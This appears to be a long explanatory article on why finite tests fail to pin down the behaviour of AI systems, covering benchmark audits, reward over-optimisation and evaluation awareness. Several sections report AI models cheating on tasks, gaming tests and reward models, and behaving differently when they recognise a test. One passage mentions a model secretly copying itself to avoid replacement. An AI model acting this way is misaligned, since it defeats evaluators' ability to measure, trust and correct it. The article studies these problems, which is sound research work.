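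The prompt "abaa" already breaks the second rule, but a model can still satisfy the first by adding "bb". No such prompts occur in the data, so the test loss doesn't depend on how a model completes them. Ordinary training produced models that balanced the letters 43.7% of the time. The researchers trained other models with additional examples that encouraged or discouraged this behaviour. All reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they balanced the letters.

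Reizinger and colleagues also proved that, for a certain family of artificial languages, a model can come as close as desired to the correct distribution and still lack in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. The proof changes the model's answers only on long prompts that are extremely rare. Two networks can also compute exactly the same function with different parameters and then respond differently to further training, so a test of outputs alone may not show which would be easier to adapt.

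These results show that models with equal loss can behave differently, but they don't show how much commercial language models with equal loss usually differ. The researchers had to add special training examples to produce the extreme cases, and the proof constructs its model by hand. The 43.7% result is encouraging in one respect, because ordinary training favoured a sensible extension of the rule even though the loss did not require it.

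### The choice of optimiser

Choices other than the seed can also select a different rule. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) studied the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters during training. They trained four types of network with three optimisers to predict how much the share prices of large American companies would fluctuate the next day, and scored the networks on 564,795 held-out observations.

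In the most controlled experiment, networks of the same type started with identical parameters and saw the training data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing the optimiser made the predictions differ 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as repeating the run with either optimiser did. The predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the networks' errors differed by less than 0.7% of it.

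These differences affected the portfolios that the researchers chose using the forecasts. The portfolios had similar returns for their risk before trading costs, but the amount of buying and selling they required varied by up to 58%. That matters to a fund that pays for each trade, even though the test losses were almost the same.

The finding may not hold as strongly on other tasks. Share prices are noisy, so many different forecasts can have nearly the same error, and a simple linear formula did slightly better on average than every type of network Cortesi and colleagues tried. They contrast this task with vision and language, where changing the optimiser often changes the test score too.

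One response is to use several rules together. Banerjee and colleagues studied systems that refer a case to a human expert when a group of models is narrowly divided or when small changes to the input alter their predictions. Compared with checking a single model, this substantially reduced unreviewed mistakes and moderately increased referrals. But models can agree and all be wrong, as nearly all the BERT models were on passive sentences.

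### Finding the smallest separating test

If two candidate rules agree on all the available data, a tester can search for an input on which they disagree. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for searching for the cheapest such input. For a triage rule, it would work roughly as follows.

1. List the candidate rules that fit all the records.
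2. Starting from one patient's record, find the smallest change to the symptoms that makes two candidates disagree.
3. Ask the doctor for the right answer for the changed record, and discard every candidate that gets it wrong.
4. Repeat until no change within a chosen limit separates any of the remaining candidates.

If the correct rule was on the original list, all the remaining candidates now agree with it on every change within the limit. The tester can confirm that the search is complete without knowing which candidate is correct. Adding ordinary records can't provide this guarantee if the relevant combinations never occur in them. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that if the two most different candidates disagree on n changes, any method limited to such records will, in the worst case, be wrong on at least n/2 changes.

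One experiment used images of three handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink varied with the size of the digit. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no mistakes on held-out images. When the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels 26% of the time, as often as a colour-based rule's would. In a separate experiment, the method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify which of several simplified descriptions matched what a network was responding to.

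With a limit of two changed symptoms, the guarantee covers only 210 of the more than one million other symptom combinations for one patient. Finding the smallest separating change can also take an impractical amount of computing when many changes are possible. Most importantly, the guarantee requires the correct description to be on the list. When a network bypassed an internal part that all the candidate descriptions relied on, some certificates were wrong without any warning. Twenty additional random checks caught 69% of these.

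### What stress tests add

Stress tests measure behaviour on inputs that rarely appear in a random sample. A thousand sentences with swapped subjects and objects can distinguish a BERT model that gets none right from one that gets 66% right, even though the two may score the same on thousands of ordinary sentences. The margin of error on 1,000 independent sentences is only about 6 points, even for the best of 100 models, and the differences McCoy and colleagues found are far larger. The margin would be wider if the sentences shared templates, but choosing the model with the best score can still bring a real improvement on that type of sentence.

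The improvement may not extend to other behaviours. D'Amour and colleagues found that results on different language stress tests were mostly weakly correlated, so a model that handles negation well may still make errors on misspelled text. Choosing among seeds also can't supply an ability that the training procedure never produces. None of the 100 BERT models handled passive sentences correctly, and McCoy and colleagues suggest using more representative training data or models with stronger inductive biases. Because each result applies to one trained model, developers have to repeat the stress tests whenever they retrain.

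A stress test also covers only the conditions that somebody thought to vary. Moving the coin shows whether an agent has learned to run to the wall, but not whether it would chase any other yellow object. Some failures appear only when several conditions change together. If 30 yes-or-no conditions might differ between training and use, testers could try changing all 435 pairs of conditions, but there are more than a billion combinations.

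## Experiments and audits: programs and policies trained to pass a fixed check

Programmers also rely on finite test sets, which they usually write by hand. A unit test runs part of a program on one input and compares the output with the expected answer. A program can pass all its unit tests and still be wrong on other inputs. This is more likely when a person or a machine keeps changing the program until the tests pass.

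### A wrong program that passes every test

Suppose a programmer asks a language model for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, meaning the middle value once the numbers are in order. The programmer checks it with three tests:

| Input | Expected output |
|---|---|
| 7 | 7 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 4, 6, 8, 9, 11 | 8 |

A model's function for finding the median returns the number in the middle position without sorting the list. It passes all three tests because the lists are already in order. For the list 5, 1, 3 it returns 1, but the median is 3. A thousand more sorted lists would not reveal the mistake. If five different numbers are in random order, the median is in the middle position only one time in five, so testing the function on three such lists would reveal the mistake with a probability of 99.2%.

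A test can also reject a correct program. Most textbooks define the median of a list with an even number of entries as the average of the two middle values, but some programs return the lower one. If the programmer never said which to use, a test that expects 2 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 will fail a reasonable function that returns 2.5.

### Automated program repair

Automated repair tools search for programs that pass a fixed set of tests. GenProg, an early example, starts with a program that fails at least one test and tries many small edits, such as deleting a line or copying one from elsewhere in the program, until every test passes. Because the search uses the tests, the pass rate is a training score and has the weaknesses described earlier.

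In 2015 Zichao Qi and others rechecked the patches (sets of changes to a program's code) that GenProg and two similar tools had produced for bugs in open-source C programs. GenProg's developers had reported patches for 55 of 105 bugs, but Qi and others found that only 18 of the bugs had patches that passed the tests. The reported count was too high partly because some test scripts checked only that the program finished without an error code, not what it output. GenProg had correctly fixed only two bugs. Most of the three tools' patches removed functionality, which can satisfy a test suite that never checks whether the removed feature works. Qi and others then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as each of the others.

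Edward Smith and others tested for over-fitting more directly in the same year. They used small programs written by students, each with two independent sets of tests, so they could repair a program with one set and score it on the other. For programs that already passed most tests, the repair tools were as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. Patches were better when the tests used for repair exercised more of the program. The students' own fixes over-fitted too, and the tools did no worse.

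### Adding more tests

Language models write much better code than these tools did, but researchers still judged them with short lists of tests. HumanEval, which OpenAI published in 2021, has 164 small Python problems with an average of fewer than ten tests each. In 2023 Jiawei Liu and others released EvalPlus, which added tests automatically. A language model generated inputs, and a program varied them, for example by lengthening a list or changing a number's sign. A reference solution supplied the expected outputs.

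GPT-4's score on HumanEval fell from 88.4% to 76.2% with about 80 times as many tests. Two openly available models also overtook ChatGPT, which neither had beaten on the original tests. Liu and others also found mistakes in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions.

Extra tests based on a reference solution cannot resolve ambiguity in the original request. One problem in MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote a function that returns the largest number, but the tests require the largest whole number. Richter and Papadakis (2026) use this example in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* to examine the common safeguard of requesting the same program several times and treating disagreement as a warning. They count two programs as equivalent if the outputs match on every input in a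 finite test set.

The safeguard often fails because a model can settle on the same wrong interpretation every time. This happened on over 3% of HumanEval tasks, 11% of MBPP tasks and 32% of tasks in LiveCodeBench, a third coding benchmark. When Richter and Papadakis made the MBPP task descriptions less clear, the rate rose to over 50% on some versions. "Wrong" means different from what the tests require, so the figures include some reasonable programs that failed because of unstated requirements.

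### Reviews of SWE-bench patches

SWE-bench, published in 2023, tests models on larger programs. Each task pairs a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the code as it stood before the developers dealt with it. The model writes a patch, and an automated grader runs tests the model has not seen. In 2024 OpenAI had software developers screen out unfair tasks, and released 500 of those that remained as SWE-bench Verified.

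Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined three tools' patches that had passed on this screened set.

1. The grader runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the original problem. Wang and colleagues ran every test file in each project, and 7.8% of the passing patches failed.
2. They had a language model write new tests to separate each patch from the developers' own fix. It succeeded for 29.6% of the passing patches.
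3. They inspected 77 of these patches by hand, since a difference in behaviour is not always a mistake, and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong.

By one estimate, about 11% of passing patches are wrong, which inflates the tools' scores by a little over 6 percentage points. In one case, a mathematics library rejected ordinary points for having "imaginary coordinates" whenever a user switched off automatic evaluation. The developers corrected the check. One tool's patch instead skipped it whenever evaluation was off, so the library accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary. The patch passed because the grader's tests included no such point.

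Maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, have stricter standards than the grader. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI models and 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they approved only 68% of the human ones. After adjusting for this, METR concluded that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the grader. Many of the rejected patches were only untidy, but others left the bug in place or broke other code.

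METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, because the models had no chance to revise their work after a review, as human developers usually do. Newer models might also do better, since the most recent one in the study was from 2025.

### Tests that reject correct programs

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for the opposite kind of error. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out,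 and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which were ones a strong model had struggled with. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those 82 without inside information, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included details from release notes for a later version of the software, so contamination can help a model pass even an unfair test.

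METR's maintainers had found far fewer such cases. They reviewed failed patches for 27 tasks and found a valid one for only one task. The sample is small, and its 95% confidence interval extends to about 19%. The results may also differ because OpenAI looked for tests that would reject some correct patch, whereas METR looked at whether particular rejected patches were correct. A weak model's patch can be wrong even when the test it fails is unfair.

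In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing that benchmark too. AI agents and a researcher marked 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and engineers who reviewed the tasks separately marked 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

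The top score on those 731 tasks had risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 passes. The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so by their count the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The agents found fewer broken tasks, and by their count it must have passed at least 56. Some of these passes may be lucky guesses about unstated requirements. Others may be incomplete patches that passed weak tests, which the engineers most often chose as the main fault for 9.4% of all tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied existing solutions.

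### How the two kinds of error combine

Let s be the share of tasks that a model really solves, r the chance that the tests reject a correct solution, and a the chance that they accept a wrong one. The expected score is:

score = s · (1 − r) + (1 − s) · a

Suppose the test rejects 10% of correct solutions (r) and accepts 20% of incorrect ones (a). A model that solves 20% of the tasks will score 34%, and a model that solves 90% will score 83%. The test overstates the weaker model's success rate and understates the stronger one's, so the difference between them shrinks from 70 points to 49. A model that solves two-thirds of the tasks gets an accurate score because the errors cancel, although the test misclassifies about 13% of its solutions.

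If r and a are the same for every model, the ranking is still correct. But EvalPlus found that the weak tests helped some models more than others, so this cannot be assumed. OpenAI also found signs that models were more likely to pass a task's unfair tests if they had seen the task in training.

Benchmarks that only check a final answer have similar problems. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, compares a model's answer with a recorded one. In June 2026 Epoch published a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A wrong recorded answer makes the test reject correct solutions, and even when the recorded answer is right, a model can get credit for reaching it by faulty reasoning.

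### Whether the test measures what its name says

A test can be scored without error and still measure something other than what its name suggests. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. In a 2025 review by Andrew Bean and others, 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned concepts whose meaning researchers dispute, such as reasoning. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

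These findings concern how researchers designed and reported the benchmarks. They do not show how inaccurate any particular score is, and a benchmark with a vague definition may still predict useful behaviour. But METR's patch reviews show that a benchmark's name can mislead. A high score on SWE-bench Verified is evidence that a model can write patches that pass particular tests, but software engineering also includes writing patches that a maintainer wants to keep.

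### Optimising against a reward model

Nobody can write a complete list of unit tests for a good summary or helpful advice, so developers optimise language models against reward models, which usually learn from people's choices between two answers. In theory, optimising against such a proxy can lead to anything from steady improvement to serious harm, depending on the reward model's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happened in practice in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a second reward model in place of people because collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive.

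1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the "gold" model.
2. The gold model judged 100,000 pairs of answers. On 90,000 of these judgements they trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimised a language model's answers against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model itself to earn higher proxy scores.
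4. They scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

They measured how far optimisation had moved the answers from the original model's behaviour by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, this divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With the original model's score set to zero, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

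reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β · ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. Roughly, α describes how much early optimisation helps, and β how strongly further optimisation counteracts that benefit. In both cases the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

In these formulas, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. For example, with made-up constants α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gold score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 samples and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. The decline is slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

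Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. They are less sure of the reinforcement-learning formula for very small changes, since it implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0.

Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores, although training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely helped. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. In reinforcement learning, adding a penalty on KL divergence had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this last result may depend on their training settings.

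They also considered which of Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms caused the fall in gold scores. If gold scores and the proxy's errors are independent and follow bell curves, the regressional mechanism can make the gains smaller than expected but cannot explain the fall. The researchers attribute the fall mostly to the extremal mechanism. For example, if longer answers were better within the training data, the proxy might learn to reward length and keep doing so after extra length had stopped helping.

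However, the gold model is also a learned rule, and the experiment measures only the gap between it and the proxies. Human judges can also prefer an answer that merely looks right, so their recorded choices can differ from what they actually want. Gao and colleagues name this difference as the main limitation of the study.

### What later experiments changed

The rise and fall also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods' results, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the effect and may have made it worse.

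Developers also use rubrics, lists of criteria against which a language model grades each answer. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions peaked at 31.2% on a separate gold measure at about step 240. By step 600 its gold score had fallen, while its rubric score had risen to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. More explicit criteria therefore did not prevent over-optimisation, at least on the unfamiliar questions in the gold measure.

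One remedy for over-optimisation is to collect fresh judgements on the improved model's answers and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add β · d · ln k to the gold score, if the constants stayed the same. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but improvements began to level off after three rounds. Using several reward models together also helps, though Jacob Eisenstein and others found in 2023 that it does not eliminate over-optimisation.

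Gao and colleagues had found no neat formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows in proportion to:

√min(ln M, K)

In one theoretical model, M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of those answers is on average at most √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations better than a typical one. The limit on KL divergence, K, should therefore grow only in line with ln M, because optimising further would exploit errors in the proxy.

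Aouad and colleagues tested how peak gold scores depend on M, the number of comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and values of M between 600 and 300,000. For the smallest proxy, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores, but plain ln M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish between them. The evidence for the square root was stronger with larger proxies and error-free labels. Either formula implies rapidly diminishing returns, since increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √ln M by only 40%. The study used no human judgements and did not train any language models against the proxies, so we do not yet know whether the formula holds for ordinary reinforcement learning.

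Not every imperfect proxy produces a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every true score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks answers perfectly, so optimising against it does no harm.

### A measurement that depends on how cheating is scored

Gao and colleagues thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that could. Later models sometimes get round the checks they face. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

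METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate therefore depended mainly on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
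|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks if it had been unable to cheat. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

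METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond its leading rivals', but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so rewording them could shift the estimate even if the model's abilities stayed the same.

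## Experiments: systems that can tell a test from real use

A system that can tell a test from real use may have faults that appear only outside tests. Testers can catch a model that cheats during a test, but more tests of the same sort won't reveal these faults.

### The Volkswagen emissions software

From the 2009 to the 2015 model years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States whose engine software detected the official laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls in full during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars passed their laboratory tests for years. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements taken on ordinary roads with portable instruments. Two of the three cars they tested far exceeded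 the limit, and both were Volkswagens. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, when about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

If an inspector had run 1,000 laboratory tests without a failure, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. That bound would have been correct for the laboratory, but nearly every affected car would have failed on the road.

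Ordinary distribution shift is easier to deal with than a system that can tell a test from real use. If the second hospital's patients are older, the hospital can send its records to the developers, who can test the triage rule on them. This works because the rule gives the same answer to the same symptoms wherever the question comes from. If the answer also depended on signs of a test, testing the rule on the hospital's records could change its answers.

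Evaluation awareness is behaviour that depends on signs that the system is being tested. Some researchers also use the term for the ability to recognise a test, but a system can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Evaluation awareness can be deliberate, as with the switch that Volkswagen's engineers wrote, but training could also produce it by accident, as with the "saferous" rules that Ebtekar and colleagues describe.

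### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what a tester can infer about a system that may respond to signs of the test. He uses four definitions:

- The evaluation regime is a finite testing procedure. It determines which exchanges with the system the tester can observe.
- The signal is any information available to the system that is correlated with the regime. It doesn't have to identify a test with certainty.
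- A hypothesis specifies how the system would behave in every possible exchange, for each value of the signal.
- The indistinguishability set contains every hypothesis that gives all possible test results the same probabilities as the true hypothesis does.

The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The tester sees the system's behaviour only in a finite set of exchanges.
2. The possible hypotheses include some under which behaviour depends on the signal.
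3. Two different hypotheses agree on every exchange in the test, for every value that the signal takes there, and disagree on some exchange outside it.

No test within this regime can therefore determine which of the two hypotheses is true. The probability of any recorded exchange is the product of the probabilities of the tester's messages and the system's replies, averaged over the values of the signal. The tester follows the same procedure under both hypotheses, and by assumption the replies have the same probabilities, so any set of records, however large, is equally likely under both.

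The third assumption contains most of the conclusion, and the proof would work without any signal. The signal matters because it gives a reason to expect the disagreement to fall between testing and use, rather than on an exchange that will never occur. Like Arvan's argument, the theorem does not establish how probable the harmful hypotheses are.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. In the test layouts, guardrails always line the bridge, while in use they appear only half the time. One agent ignores the guardrails, and another takes a risky shortcut when it sees too few of them. Over 100,000 test attempts each, the first failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the rates were 0.024% and 48.4%. A tester who suspected that the guardrails mattered could have removed some and found the fault within a few attempts, much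 as moving the coin exposed the fault in CoinRun. With a language model, the tester may not know which of many details to vary.

He also trained a small language model to switch between two harmless policies depending on whether its instructions stated that it was being tested. This shows that a model can learn such a rule, but not that ordinary training tends to produce one.

Behavioural tests can reveal failures, help compare systems and support estimates of how often a system misbehaves under the tested conditions. But it is a mistake to treat those estimates as facts about its behaviour under all conditions. Santos-Grueiro doesn't conclude that such tests are useless, or that a system that passes them is deceptive.

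He also derives a limit on how much behaviour can differ between testing and use. If the two settings are equally likely beforehand, then:

difference in behaviour ≤ √(2 · I)

The left-hand side is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any kind of action. I is the mutual information between the signal and the setting, which measures how much the signal reveals about the setting. It is zero if the signal reveals nothing and about 0.69 if it identifies the setting with certainty. The formula guarantees a difference of at most 10 percentage points only if I is at most 0.005, less than 1% of its maximum. Even a signal that reveals little about the setting can therefore make the guarantee weak, although the system may not use that information. The signal includes everything the system observes, so an ordinary difference in the mix of requests also adds to I.

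### How well language models recognise tests

Researchers measure recognition directly by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it came from a test. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. In 2025 Joe Needham and others tested nine leading models this way on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

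Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on 12 newer models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three companies' families scored highest. An AUROC of 0.89 implies that some cut-off would flag test transcripts at least 53 percentage points more often than transcripts from real use. A model with that ability could behave very differently in the two settings.

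The scores depend on which questions researchers ask and which transcripts they use. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen to suit one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08. They also found that every model rated transcripts of Claude models at work as less test-like than those of GPT or Gemini models, so the choice of transcripts can change the ranking. About 76% of the collection's test transcripts are chats, compared with 56% of those from real use, so a rule that labelled every chat a test would score about 0.60 from the format alone.

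A model that answers correctly when asked whether it is being tested might never consider the question on its own. Researchers therefore also look for mentions of testing in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers examined part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed only to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. During it, the share of safety-test attempts in which the model wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of ability, it stayed at zero.

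The rise doesn't seem to come from a few badly designed exercises. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), the head of Apollo Research, reports another experiment in which researchers removed every training example that mentioned testing, and such mentions still became more common during training. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a similar rise in Chinese models, which went from almost no signs of recognizing tests to nearly the American level within months.

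A model can recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's scenarios, which tempted the model to falsify a log, the share of attempts that included reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of the ability training and release. Misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the later training had given the model better reasons for behaving well or had only stopped it from writing down its thoughts about grading or oversight.

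Developers now report on models' recognition of tests in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. The same month, Anthropic described Mythos 5's rate of recognition as significant and said the recognition was "not always verbalized".

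A later card, for Mythos 5.2, reports that readings of the model's internal activity connected recognition of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10, with 6 or more counting as a connection. cheema objects that the card gives little or no information about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that information, the 43% can't be used to correct the model's other safety results.

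### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The best evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour comes from experiments that change this recognition and keep the task the same. Hobbhahn reports that covert misbehaviour increased when researchers deleted reasoning about tests from a model's chain of thought, and decreased when they inserted such reasoning. Both effects were clear, but neither accounted for all of the model's behaviour. The model may also still recognise a test after the reasoning is deleted.

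Researchers can instead dampen the internal activity associated with recognising a test. When Anthropic did this to Claude Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from an operator, while other results hardly changed (quoted in thezvi, *Claude Opus 4.6*). Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be less safe in real use than in tests. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with a real attacker. Anthropic also found only modest effects on behaviour in Sonnet 5, even though that model's internal activity largely separated tests from real use.

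A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this in an artificial scenario that gives models an opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts when it was not told and 7% when it was. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The work used one scenario and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. A model that behaves differently when told it is being tested might also do so when it notices signs of a test for itself.

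Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In November 2026 the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real uses of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, they mentioned a test in their written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

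The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than simply recognizing that it was a test. They respected the warnings in 61.3% of attempts where their reasoning correctly identified the purpose, but in only 22.8% of attempts where it concluded that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. The researchers did not assign these guesses at random, so a confusing warning could have caused both the wrong guess and the failure. They also caution that they could only approximately match the test attempts with real cases.

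Schoen and Nitishinskaya likewise found reasoning about oversight alongside both good and bad behaviour. In one scenario, this reasoning increased during training, while the rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it started. Models' ability to recognise tests is therefore well established. Recognition has affected behaviour in several models, but the effects differ in size and direction, so a tester who knows only that a model recognised the test can't tell whether its score is too high or too low.

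### Questionnaires about what a model would do

A test can also differ from use because the system only describes what it would do and never acts. In many safety tests, the model reads a short story and says what it would do, often by choosing from a few answers. In one item from the TrustLLM test, the model is a babysitter who can either keep the child safe or expose it to something potentially lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that such answers are poor evidence of how an agent built on the same model would act.

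They identify two assumptions behind the usual reading of these tests. Answers to the descriptions must carry over to the model's behaviour once it works as an agent, and that behaviour must carry over from one real situation to another. Evaluation awareness threatens the second assumption. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the first, and compare answering a questionnaire with working as an agent in four respects:

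- A questionnaire states the relevant facts in a paragraph. An agent may have to piece them together from emails, files and chat messages about lunch.
- A questionnaire offers a choice of answers. An agent may be able to do almost anything a person can do with a keyboard and mouse.
- An agent interacts with its surroundings over many steps, while most questionnaires score a single reply.
- The internal processing that produces an answer can differ from the processing that guides a long task.

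For example, a questionnaire might ask whether the model would secretly copy itself to avoid being replaced. A model working as an agent would instead read about its replacement in a routine message, and nobody would mention copying. A model that reliably answers "no" on the questionnaire may never represent the agent's situation as the same choice.

These differences show that the inference needs evidence, but not that it fails. Psychologists accept a questionnaire about extraversion if its results correlate with how outgoing people are in daily life, and researchers could check safety questionnaires against agents' actions in the same way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe their case as preliminary and the question as open. Their objection also doesn't apply to questionnaires with a narrower purpose, such as testing whether a model can predict people's moral judgements.

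### Remedies and what they assume

Researchers disagree about how to make up for what recognisable tests miss. One approach is to draw tests from real use so that they are harder to recognise. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic builds scenarios from its staff's transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure. OpenAI researchers have proposed removing the last reply from a real conversation and having the model under test write a new one. When Li and colleagues regenerated up to nine messages in this way, the family of models that had produced the original conversation still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversation looked. Infobae reports that OpenAI also warns that simulated tool results can contain inconsistencies that reveal a test even when the conversation is real.

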